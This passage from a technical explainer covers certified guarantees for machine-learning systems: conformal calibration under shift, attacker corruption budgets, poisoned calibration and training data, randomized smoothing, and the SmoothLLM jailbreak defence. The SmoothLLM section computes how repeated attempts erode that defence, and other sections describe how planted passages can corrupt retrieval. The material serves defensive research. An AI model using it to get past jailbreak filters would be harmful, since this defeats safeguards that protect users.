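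The theorem assumes that the weights are correct. Developers can estimate them without new labels by training a classifier to tell questions in use from calibration questions, but Angelopoulos and colleagues leave a full study of estimated weights to later work. The weights are easier to obtain when the developers cause the shift themselves. Prinster and colleagues consider an agent whose policy, its probability of choosing each action, changes during training. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the new one chooses it 30% of the time, the weight is exactly 3, as long as the environment stays the same. Their method also caps this ratio to keep the new policy close to the behaviour that the data cover.

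Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, allow for changes that nobody can describe so precisely. The developers give each calibration example a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and the new example a weight of 1. The chance that a prediction set misses the true answer can then exceed α by at most the coverage gap:

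> (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of examples and its distribution after swapping example i with the new example. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the gap disappears. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example, because the swap changes two positions in the sequence.

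Suppose 500 calibration questions come from the current population and 499 older ones come from a population at a distance of 0.2. With equal weights, the gap could reach 499 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000, or about 20 percentage points. Giving each older question a weight of only 0.1 lowers this limit to about 3.6 points, but it also reduces the total weight, which raises the smallest certifiable target from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The distances are unknown in practice, so the formula is mainly a reason to favour recent examples.

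### Thresholds carried to new datasets

In the preprint *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested what happens when developers calibrate on one dataset and move to another without recalibrating. Kotte calibrated thresholds for six open-weight language models on extracting names from news articles, then applied them to social media posts and Wikipedia text. For four of the models, Kotte also applied thresholds calibrated on trivia questions to questions that people had typed into Google. That made 16 transfers, each with a target of 10% for the average loss among the outputs the system chose to show, which is a conditional rate, unlike the staff assistant's 5% of all questions.

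The thresholds missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers. In the other two, the system withheld nearly everything. In four transfers, the outputs the system showed had a higher average loss than the model's outputs as a whole. This suggests that the confidence scores no longer separated good outputs from bad ones, although some of these averages may come from very few outputs.

In every transfer, however, the base risk, which is the average loss when the model answers everything, was between 40% and 84% on the new data. Kotte shows that a system with base risk μ must withhold at least a fraction (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its outputs to keep the average loss of those it shows at α. For a target of 10%, that is a third of outputs at the lowest of these base risks and 82% at the highest. The original datasets were also hard, and even without a shift Kotte could certify almost no system for extracting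 names or answering questions at 10%. The experiment is good evidence that an old threshold gives no protection on a much harder task, but it does not show how often thresholds fail when the target is achievable, or how much of the failure the shift caused.

### Adjusting the threshold in use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, updates the system as results come in. In a version for the staff assistant, the developers change the threshold after each question by

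> new λ = old λ + γ × (loss − α)

where γ is a step size. With γ = 0.01 and α = 5%, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0095, and a correct or withheld one lowers it by 0.0005. The two movements cancel when 1 question in 20 produces a wrong answer.

Adding up these changes over T questions makes the intermediate thresholds drop out:

> average loss = α + (final λ − first λ) ÷ (γT)

If confidence scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold cannot climb much above 1, because above 1 the assistant withholds everything and the threshold starts to fall. If the threshold starts at 0.5, the average loss over 10,000 questions is therefore at most about 5.5%. This bound holds for any questions and any population shift, so it does not require exchangeability.

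Over the first 100 questions, the same formula allows an average of 56%. If an overnight change makes every answer wrong, the assistant can show 53 wrong answers in a row before the threshold passes 1. Withholding later answers brings the average back down but doesn't help the employees who saw the errors. The formula limits the total over time but doesn't limit the probability that the next answer is wrong. The average is still a share of all questions, so the error rate among shown answers can be higher. Someone also has to find out promptly whether each shown answer was right.

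Kotte tried an adaptive threshold on the same 16 transfers and again counted 14 misses, for all seven step sizes tested. This is weak evidence against the method, because the update printed in the preprint has the wrong sign. The system shows an output when its score is at or above the threshold, but the printed update lowers the threshold after an error, so the system shows more outputs after each mistake. In one transfer it withheld only 1% of outputs although their average loss was 53%. With the correct sign, losses that high would have raised the threshold within a few hundred outputs. The sign error also casts doubt on a more favourable result for gradual change, in which adaptation reduced the misses from 15 of 25 settings to 1.

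Kotte's alternative is a monitor that answers only at thresholds where the average expected loss so far has a provable upper limit. It met the target in all 16 transfers, and it answered 65% to 97% of inputs on datasets where the target was achievable. The monitor needs a label for every input, including the ones it declines. Its proof concerns an average over past inputs, so a sudden change can still make the next answer wrong.

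## The corruption budget

Attackers sometimes change a system's inputs to make it fail, and past data are a poor guide to what they will try next. A guarantee against an attacker therefore depends on its corruption budget, and the proof covers only changes within that budget.

A complete corruption budget states what the attacker can alter, such as pixel values or the text of a passage, and by how much, in stated units. It also states the stage of the attack, which may target the training data, the calibration set or the inputs the system receives in use. Finally, it states what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker can predict the system's random numbers.

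*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) spells out all of this for ProxC, a low-compute test that uses one noisy copy of an input to decide whether to trust the classifier's label. The attacker knows the model's structure and weights and has the clean input, but must choose the altered version before the system draws its noise. The system draws new noise for every query, so nobody has to keep a single seed secret forever. If the attacker could predict the noise, they would be attacking a fixed classifier on a known noisy copy, and the proof would no longer apply.

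The staff assistant's budget can allow the attacker to know everything, because if one passage can change only one vote, its writer's knowledge makes no difference.

| Part of the budget | ProxC on images | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Pixel values | Text of the retrieved passages |
| Size and units | A straight-line (ℓ2) distance of, for example, 0.14 | Any text in at most 1 of 10 passages |
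| Stage | Use | Use |
| Attacker's knowledge | The model and the clean image, but not the noise | Everything |

A certificate for inputs altered during use does not protect against attacks at other stages. Cullen and colleagues mention backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants during training and triggers later.

### Distances and units

Most image certificates use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. If every value changes by the same amount t, the ℓ∞ distance is t, but the ℓ2 distance is t × √150,528, or about 388t. No change with an ℓ∞ distance of t can have a larger ℓ2 distance than that, so for an image with d values:

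> guaranteed ℓ∞ radius = ℓ2 radius ÷ √d

On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5 ÷ 388, or about 0.0013. Ordinary image files store 256 levels for each value, so one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is about a third of that. A stored value can't change by less than one level, so the certificate does not cover changing every value at once, even by the smallest possible amount. It does cover changes to fewer values, such as one level on about 16,000 of them or 127 levels on a single one.

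The ℓ2 radius would have to be about 12.2 to cover any change of up to 8 levels per value, a common budget in tests of attacks. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 also loses a lot. An ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels, or 0.031, guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because an attacker might concentrate the whole ℓ2 change in one value. So two certificates with the same radius in different norms are not equally strong.

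The guarantee must also state the pixel scale. A radius of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 255 times smaller than a radius of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Neither distance matches how different two images look to people. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half white, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels from 0 to 1 in all three values. The ℓ2 distance is √672, or about 26. That is 52 times the radius of 0.5, yet a viewer would hardly notice the shift. Cullen and colleagues therefore warn that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images.

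### Counting words, passages and features

A corruption budget for text limits the number of changes, because a word or character can't be altered slightly the way a pixel can be darkened slightly. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The edit distance is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Adding a word at the start of a sentence and deleting its last word takes only two edits, but it can change the word at every position, which makes the Hamming distance as large as the number of words in the sentence.

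The guarantee must also state whether the budget counts documents or passages. Suppose someone uploads one false document to the company's files, and the search component splits it into five passages that all reach the top 10. The attacker has corrupted one document but five passages, so a guarantee for k = 1 passage does not apply. The developers could restore the guarantee by limiting retrieval to one passage per document.

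Additions and removals may need separate limits. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses separate limits for data made of yes-or-no features, where "no" is usually far more common. For example, if the features record which of 1,000 words occur in a message and only 20 do, deleting 10 words removes half of the content, while adding 10 leaves all of it in place. Under a single limit, both would count as 10 changes.

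A certificate must also cover different texts for insertion than for deletion. A system in use receives only the altered text, so to show that the attack did not change the answer, the certificate must cover every clean text from which the received text could have come. These are the received text with words deleted if the attacker can insert words, and the received text with words inserted if the attacker can delete them. In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set of possible clean texts the inverse ball.

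Suppose a filter forwards any message containing the word "refund" to the finance team, and an attacker can insert one word. If a message arrives with "refund" in it once, the attacker may have inserted that word. A certificate that checks deletions would not approve the message, because the filter would not forward it without "refund". A certificate that checks insertions would wrongly approve it, because inserting another word cannot change the result. If the message arrives without "refund", no deletion can change the result, so the certificate that checks deletions correctly approves it.

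Replacement does not have this problem, since one replacement can undo another. The assistant's budget is a replacement budget as long as the search component always returns 10 passages and the attacker controls the text of one.

When a budget counts changes, a proof can often cover only a few. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested certificates on sorting news articles into four topics, counting changes in tokens (words or pieces of words). An existing smoothing certificate for edits covered 89.3% of articles against one edit, 61.8% against three and 14.6% against five. ProxC, which they calibrated for insertions only, approved 70.7%, 23.9% and 4.5%.

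### Worst-case losses in calibration

The staff assistant's developers score each calibration question by its worst-case loss because a question with a corrupted passage is not exchangeable with clean calibration questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose this adjustment for adversarial risks.

This worst-case loss depends only on the clean question, its clean passages and the threshold. If the clean questions are exchangeable, their worst-case losses are too. A stricter threshold cannot raise the loss under any one corruption, so it cannot raise the largest of these losses. The calibration rule therefore still keeps the expected worst-case loss on the next question at or below α. An attack within the budget cannot cause more than the worst-case loss, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker waits until the company has published its threshold and chooses a new corruption for every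 question.

Only the clean version of the new question, which nobody sees, has to be exchangeable with the calibration questions. So the attacker must not control which clean questions arrive. Someone who floods the assistant with questions on its weakest topic changes the population that the 5% refers to, even without altering a passage.

Suppose the assistant takes one vote from each passage and its confidence is the number of votes for the leading answer. On one calibration question, a wrong answer gets 6 votes and the right answer gets 4. At a threshold of 7 votes, the assistant withholds its answer, so ordinary calibration records no loss. But corrupting one of the 4 passages that voted for the right answer could give the wrong answer a seventh vote. The assistant would then show the wrong answer, so the worst-case loss is 1.

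Suppose that, without corruption, a wrong answer has at least 6 votes on 90 of the 999 questions, at least 7 on 45, at least 8 on 20 and at least 9 on 8. One corrupt passage can add only one vote to any answer, so in the worst case a wrong answer has at least 8 votes on 45 questions, the same number on which it had at least 7 without corruption.

| Votes needed to answer | Losses on clean passages | Losses with one corrupt passage |
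|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45 | 90 |
| 8 | 20 | 45 |
| 9 | 8 | 20 |

The rule allows 49 losses. Calibrating on clean passages would set the threshold at 7 votes, but calibrating on worst-case losses raises it to 8. Each further corrupt passage in the budget raises the threshold by one. With a budget of k = 3 corrupt passages, all 10 votes must agree, and at k = 4 the assistant withholds everything.

Most systems do not allow such an easy count, but developers can instead use an upper bound on the worst loss. If the bound is too high, the only effect is that the assistant withholds more answers than it needs to.

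*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes a way to avoid working out the worst case for each example. The developers add random noise to every calibration input and to the new one, which keeps them exchangeable, and then use the mathematics of randomized smoothing to limit how much an attacker can raise the average loss. Zargarbashi and colleagues build ProxC on this idea. Its loss is 1 when the test approves a label that an attack has changed. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, developers calibrate to a stricter target:

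> stricter target = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

Φ reverses Φ⁻¹, turning a number of standard deviations back into a share. If the average loss on clean inputs with added noise is at or below the stricter target, moving each input by up to r can raise that average to at most α.

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the stricter target is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. No method of this type can certify a target below 1/(n + 1) with n calibration images, so r = 0.75 would require about 1,200 images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500, which probably explains why they report no ProxC results at 0.75 for this version of the test. A larger budget can therefore require more calibration data even when the final target stays the same.

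### False records in the calibration set

Now suppose an attacker may have falsified up to k of the 999 calibration records, in any way, without adding or removing any. The developers can keep the 5% guarantee by lowering the allowed number of losses from 49 to 49 − k.

To prove this, let S(λ) be the number of losses the developers count at threshold λ, and S\*(λ) the number they would have counted with the true records. Each false record can hide at most one loss, so S\*(λ) ≤ S(λ) + k at every threshold. The developers choose the lowest threshold at which S(λ) is at most 49 − k. At that threshold, S\*(λ) is at most 49, so the ordinary rule would have accepted it on the true records.

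The ordinary rule picks the lowest threshold that qualifies. The developers' threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one they would have chosen with the true records, and a stricter threshold cannot raise the loss on the new question. Since the threshold from the true records keeps the expected loss at or below 5%, the developers' threshold does too. If no threshold meets the lower count, the assistant withholds everything and the loss is zero.

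With 10 false records, the developers can allow 39 losses. With 49 false records they can allow no losses, and with 50 they cannot certify anything. If they ignore the false records and still allow 49 losses, the true count may be as high as 49 + k, where k is the number of false records. The bound then rises to (50 + k) ÷ 1,000, or 6% for 10 false records.

The company cannot determine k from the records alone. It has to justify k from what it knows about who had access, for example that an untrusted contractor labelled only 10 of the questions.

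The type of tampering matters here too, because deleting records of losses does much more damage than diluting them with added records. If the attacker can only add records, up to 10 of the 999 may be additions, so the true set may have only 989. The rule becomes (losses + 1) ÷ 990 ≤ 5%, which allows 48 losses. If the attacker can only delete records, the true set may have had 1,009, including 10 losses that were deleted, and the developers can allow only 39.

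Subtracting k is also more conservative than necessary if the attacker can change each record only slightly. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker can change the features of at most k records, each within a stated distance. They consider every clean calibration set that could have produced the poisoned one and use the most conservative threshold among them. They use a similar search for false labels.

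They also combine protection for the calibration set with protection against inputs altered during use. For the assistant, the developers apply the lower count to the worst-case losses. With 10 false records and one corrupt passage, they can allow 39 such losses. At 8 votes there are 45 losses, so the assistant now needs 9 votes.

Poisoned training data normally leave the average guarantee intact, because it holds even for a badly trained model. However, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* that an attacker who knows the calibration set could train the model to do well on those examples and badly on others, which breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee depends on. Even without that knowledge, an attacker can change the output for individual inputs.

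Scholten and Günnemann certify individual outputs. Their system gives each image a set of possible labels, and they prove either that no poisoning within the budget could remove a label from the set or that none could add one. The budget counts inserted images, deleted images and flipped labels. Altering an image by any amount counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

Both defences divide the data so that one poisoned example affects only one group. The training defence assigns each image to a group using the sum of its pixel values, trains one classifier per group, and scores a label by the share of classifiers that vote for it. The calibration defence divides the calibration images in the same way, computes a separate threshold and label set from each group, and keeps the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

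One test used 22 calibration groups and a target of 10%, for which the formula requires a label to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets to enter the final set. A label that appears in all 22 stays in the final set if 4 records are poisoned but can be removed with 5, while adding a label that appears in none would take 18. Proving that an attacker cannot add labels is therefore much easier than proving that an attacker cannot remove them. With 15 poisoned calibration records, over 87% of the final sets provably gained no label.

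The next table gives their results for removing labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, with 1,000 calibration images.

| Data poisoned | Examples poisoned | Sets that provably lose no label | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 4 | Over 93% | 0.94 |
| Training | 4 | Over 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 3 of each | Over 31% | 3.41 |

Protection against poisoned training images is weaker because those images can change both the threshold and the scores of the new image. This protection also makes the sets larger, since each classifier learns from only a hundredth of the data. An average of 0.94 labels per set, however, means that some sets are empty. The formula for the cut-off of 18 treats the 22 sets as independent, although they all concern the same new image. It therefore helps that Scholten and Günnemann also measured how often the final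 sets contained the true label. On clean data, they did so 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%.

### SmoothLLM and the assumption that attacks are fragile

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends against jailbreaks by making m copies of a prompt, changing some randomly chosen characters in each, and running the model on every copy. A classifier must then judge whether each response is harmful. If more than half are, the system returns one of the harmful responses. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

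The SmoothLLM certificate applies to prompts that consist of a harmful request followed by an added string of characters. It assumes that the string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if the defence changes at least k of the string's characters and works if it changes fewer. Here k counts the characters that the defence changes and does not limit what the attacker can write.

Given the assumption, we can calculate the chance that the defence works. Take a prompt of 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the added string, and let the defence change 24 characters in each copy. On average, 10 of these changes fall in the string. If k = 8, a copy is harmless when at least 8 changes fall in the string, which has a probability of about 86%. With 10 copies, the chance that at least 5 are harmless is 99.9%.

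Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one and support it with measurements. When they changed 10% of the characters in strings from a known attack, some kinds of change brought its success rate below 1%. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success fades gradually as more characters change and does not reach zero. They therefore allow an attack to succeed with probability at most ε after k or more changes, and call such a string (k, ε)-unstable. The chance that a copy comes out harmless is then at least

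> (1 − ε) × chance that at least k changes fall in the string

With ε = 5%, the 86% in the example falls to 82%, and the figure for 10 copies falls from 99.9% to 99.6%. The original assumption was too optimistic here because it counted every copy with 8 or more changes as safe. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe it as overly conservative, but that is true only for copies with fewer changes, which it counts as failures although some of them also stop the attack.

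The value of ε comes from experiments. Kumarappan and Mehrotra ran two known attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters, starting from 500 malicious prompts, and fitted a curve to the results. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted success rate after k random changes is 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. This rate first drops below 5% at k = 6 and never drops below 1.3%, so no value of k would support an ε of 1%. The other attack depends more on the meaning of the prompt than on its exact characters, and it generally survived more changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra accept that developers must repeat the fitting for their own model and the attacks they expect.

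A budget limits an attacker's actions, and someone with both the clean and the corrupted inputs can check whether the attacker kept to it. With the assistant, this only means counting the passages that differ. The set of all k-unstable strings is not a budget in this sense, although the original theorem holds for every string in it. To find out whether a string is k-unstable, someone has to run the model on many altered copies and see whether the attack still works, which is what the certificate is supposed to predict. An attacker also has no reason to use a k-unstable string if a more stable one exists.

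The assumption is therefore better read as an empirical claim about known attacks. It has some support, since Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also resisted a version of one attack adapted to the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra add that random character changes make such adaptation difficult, though not impossible in theory. But these are test results, and a stronger attack could overturn them even if the proof is correct.

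Also, ε is defined for a single string, but the experiments measure it as an average over many. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every string works on 5% of altered copies, or that 5% of strings work on all copies and the rest on none. In the second case, voting would not help against the strings that work, because every copy would produce a harmful response. The defence would fail against 5% of attacks however many copies it made, instead of the 0.4% that the formula gives for 10 copies.

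Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker does not know the random numbers and cannot adjust the prompt while the defence is processing its copies. They set no limit on the number of attempts. If each attempt fails with probability 99.6% and the system draws new random changes every time, an attacker who submits the same prompt 200 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

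## Confidence and the randomness it refers to

The 99.6% in the SmoothLLM example is a probability over which characters the defence randomly changes. Other confidence figures refer to other random draws. A guarantee has to state which draw it refers to, because an unlucky draw may spoil a single answer or every answer until the next calibration.

| Random draw | Who makes it | How often | What an unlucky draw does |
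|---|---|---|---|
| Noise samples | The certifier | For each certificate | Produces one false certificate |
| Calibration set | Whoever collects the data | Once, until recalibration | Makes the threshold too loose for all later questions |
| Test input | The people who use the system | For each question | Brings a question that the system gets wrong |
| The system's own sampling | The system | For each answer | Gives a wrong answer that another run might have avoided |

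The staff assistant's language model may choose its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the developers run each calibration question once, with the same settings that staff will use, the 5% already averages over this randomness. As with the jailbreak strings, the average does not show whether every question occasionally gets a wrong answer or a few questions always do.

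### From votes to a radius

In randomized smoothing, the certifier draws the noise. Cohen and colleagues certify an input in three steps:

1. Add noise to 100 copies of the input, label them, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Make m = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Compute p, a lower confidence limit on the candidate's true share of the vote. If p is above 50%, certify a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

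The second step needs new copies because the first step tends to pick a label that is overrepresented in its sample by chance. Suppose two labels each have a true share of exactly 50%. If the certifier fixes the candidate in advance, the probability that p exceeds 50% is at most δ. If the certifier instead picks whichever label did better in the same sample, a large enough excess of either label produces a false certificate, and the probability can double.

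For p, the certifier can use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is computed from exact binomial probabilities. If the true share were equal to this limit, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one would be exactly δ. With δ = 0.1%, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 copies give p = 98.9%, while 990 out of 1,000 give 97.6%.

To turn p into a radius, the certifier has to allow for the worst way in which the labels could be arranged around the input. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a flat boundary separates the candidate from the other labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. The boundary then lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the input. If the attacker moves the input towards it by r, the candidate's share falls to

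> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The worst-case probability of the predicted class stays above 50% as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 98.9% and σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 2.29 × 0.25, or 0.57. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the actual classifier might be the worst case.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If the candidate's true share is p, all m copies get that label with probability pᵐ, so the confidence limit is

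> p = δ^(1/m)

With nine unanimous votes and δ = 0.1%, p is only 46%, so the certifier has to abstain. With 100,000 unanimous votes, p is 99.993% and the radius is about 3.8σ. The radius would be the same even for a classifier that gives every input the same label, whose true radius is infinite. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Increasing σ also raises the largest radius that a given number of votes can certify, but the extra noise reduces accuracy.

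Readers can use this ceiling to check published radii. A summary table by Cohen and colleagues lists a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5. With their usual 100,000 samples and δ of 0.1%, the largest radius they can certify at that noise level is 1.91, so the entry requires more samples or a larger σ.

The certificate describes an ideal classifier, which returns the most likely label over all possible noise. The system in use can only estimate that label from a sample. It classifies copies of the input with new random noise added, compares the counts for the two leading labels, and abstains unless the lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The probability that it returns a label other than the ideal classifier's is then at most δ. With δ = 0.1% and 100 copies split between two labels, the system needs a split of at least 67 to 33 to return a label. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled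 photographs, Cohen and colleagues found that the system abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000.

Someone who relies on a certified radius depends on two draws of noise. The certificate may be false, and even if it is true, the vote on an altered image may return the wrong label. Each error has a probability of at most δ. An attacker can also stay within the certified radius and make the vote so close that the system usually abstains, because the certificate limits wrong labels but not abstentions.

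### Many certificates at once

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at δ = 0.1% each. By the union bound, the chance that at least one certificate is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 50%. This gives only 50% confidence that all 500 are true. If the noise is independent from image to image, the confidence rises to 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%.

To be 99.9% sure of all 500 certificates together, the certifier can divide δ by 500 and use 0.0002% for each. This costs little radius when there are many noise samples:

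| Unanimous votes | Radius for one certificate at 0.1% | Radius for 500 certificates jointly at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.16σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.23σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 3.01σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.65σ |

A certified accuracy figure can be nearly right even if a few certificates are false. One false certificate among 500 changes it by 0.2 percentage points, and with independent noise the chance of more than three false ones is below 0.2%. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy because some certificates may be false, and report that the resulting error is negligible when δ is small.

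The choice of images matters much more. One of their classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. If the 500 images were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for certified accuracy on all such images would run from about 45% to 53%. Drawing more noise for the same 500 images would not narrow this interval.

Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of reporting a false certificate. At δ = 0.1%, a vendor who certifies one image 10 times and reports the best result has up to a 1% chance of doing so. At the same δ, a service that certifies 10,000 inputs a day may issue an average of 10 false certificates daily.

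### The calibration set in hand

The assistant's 5% is an average over calibration sets, but the company has only one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) that this average suits a clinic that recalibrates on new data before every round of use. Real clinics would calibrate once, or rarely, and then treat many patients with the same threshold.

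*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much coverage depends on the calibration set. Coverage is the share of new examples whose prediction set contains the true answer. With n = 100 calibration examples and a nominal coverage of 90%, the cut-off is the 91st smallest score, because 0.9 × 101 rounds up to 91.

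The true coverage of that cut-off is the share of the population that scores no higher than it. If scores never tie, the shares computed this way for all 100 scores behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The coverage is the 91st smallest of these numbers and follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution. Its mean is 91/101, or about 90.1%, so the average guarantee holds.

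Coverage is below 90% exactly when at least 91 of the 100 numbers are below 0.9. Each number has a 90% chance of that, so the binomial formula gives

> chance of falling short = chance of at least 91 successes in 100 trials at 90% = 45%

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues put the figure at around 46%, so nearly half of the predictors calibrated this way have lower coverage than their descriptions state. Most fall only slightly short, but about 10% have coverage below 86%.

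Kladny and colleagues saw the same spread when they classified microscope images of colon tissue. With 10 calibration images, the cut-off is the largest of the 10 scores, and coverage is below 85% with probability 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. In their experiment, coverage was below 85% for 19% of calibration sets. They report that this shortfall disappeared with 200 images, although the calculated probability is still about 1.5%.

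The assistant's risk varies in the same way. Across calibration sets, it has a Beta(50, 950) distribution with a mean of 5% if the confidence scores never tie, the developers can place the threshold anywhere, and the assistant must withhold some answers to meet the target. About 48% of calibration sets give a risk above 5%, but only 5% give a risk above 6.2%.

Developers can instead bound the risk of one particular threshold. Suppose they fixed the threshold beforehand, using other data, and then counted 49 losses in 999 questions. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the risk at which the probability of 49 or fewer losses would be 5%. It is again 6.2%, because the binomial equation is the same.

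Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler limit:

> upper limit = observed average loss + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

With δ = 5%, the observed 4.9% gives an upper bound of 8.8%. The inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, but the bound is looser because it has to allow for the most variable loss possible. The exact binomial limit requires every loss to be 0 or 1.

To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5% at a threshold fixed beforehand, the developers can have at most 38 losses under the exact limit, or 11 under Hoeffding's. The average guarantee allows 49. The smallest usable calibration set also grows, from 19 questions under the average guarantee to 59 under the exact limit, because 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 5%.

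Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. An average risk of 5% could come from a risk of 50% on a tenth of calibration sets and zero on the rest. If 95% of calibration sets give a risk of 5% and the others give a risk of 100%, the average risk is 9.75%. The Beta distribution rules out such extremes for the assistant under the conditions above, but a guarantee that states only an average, or only a confidence level, does not rule them out.

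Kladny and colleagues consider bounds for a particular calibration set informative only when the set is very large, but how large it must be depends on the precision a user needs. With 999 questions, requiring 95% confidence instead of an average guarantee raises the assistant's bound from 5% to 6.2%, which many companies could accept. The effect is larger with 100 examples. The method of Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues would then use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. At least 95% of calibration sets would reach 90% coverage, but average coverage would rise to about 95% and the prediction sets would be larger.

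### Searching for a threshold

A 95% limit for a threshold fixed beforehand may not hold for one that the developers find by searching, because each unsafe threshold they try has its own chance of passing by luck. This matters most for losses that can rise as the threshold gets stricter, such as the conditional rate (the share of shown answers that are wrong).

The Bonferroni correction applies the union bound to the search. To test 100 thresholds with a total failure probability of 5%, developers test each at 0.05%. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) use this correction when filtering false claims out of AI-written image descriptions. Their loss is the share of false claims among those kept, which can rise when the filter removes a true claim. They use n = 400 calibration prompts, a target of 10%, a δ of 10% and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds.

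For a single threshold, Hoeffding's inequality adds 5.4 percentage points to the observed loss. With δ divided by 20,000, it adds 12.4 points, so no threshold could meet a 10% target even if the calibration data contained no false claims. Atabuzzaman and colleagues therefore select thresholds without dividing δ and state the weaker bound that results. With 90% confidence, the average share of false claims is at most 17.0%. A reader who saw only the 10% setting would expect a much stronger guarantee.

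Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues' Learn then Test framework for selecting thresholds includes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. Developers fix the order of the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to most permissive. They test each at the full δ, stop at the first failure, and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the assistant's developers do this with the worst-case losses from the vote-counting example, starting at 10 votes, with a target of 5% and δ = 5%:

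| Votes needed to answer | Losses in 999 with one corrupt passage | Exact 95% upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1.4% | Pass |
| 9 | 20 | 2.9% | Pass |
| 8 | 45 | 5.7% | Fail, so stop |
| 7 | 90 | Not tested | Not tested |

They choose 9 votes, whereas they could choose 8 under the average guarantee. The full δ is enough because, to choose any threshold whose true risk exceeds 5%, the developers must pass the first such threshold in the order. The population and the order determine which one that is, regardless of the calibration data, so the chance of passing it is at most 5%. If it fails, they stop. This argument doesn't depend on stricter thresholds being safer, so it also works for the conditional rate. Leaving attacks aside, if the assistant shows 400 of 999 answers at some threshold, that threshold passes a 5% limit on the conditional rate only if at most 12 of the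 400 are wrong.

The threshold at which a scan starts can decide its outcome. Kotte uses this kind of scan to limit the conditional rate of language models, with δ = 10% and up to 200 thresholds, and considers any threshold at which the model shows at least 20 outputs. Kotte's version of Hoeffding's inequality uses ln(2/δ), which adds 27 percentage points when there are 20 outputs. A 10% target requires at least 150 outputs, even if all of them are correct. A scan that starts with fewer therefore stops immediately, although a more permissive threshold with more data might have passed. Developers can avoid this by starting at a threshold that leaves enough outputs to test.

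A tighter limit also helps. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, Kotte certified 51 at strict targets with Hoeffding's inequality, and 72 with a bound that accounts for how much the losses vary. A third test certified 80. It treats the outputs as a series of bets that gain when the loss is below the target, and accepts a threshold once the winnings are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

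### A guarantee that left out its sampling error

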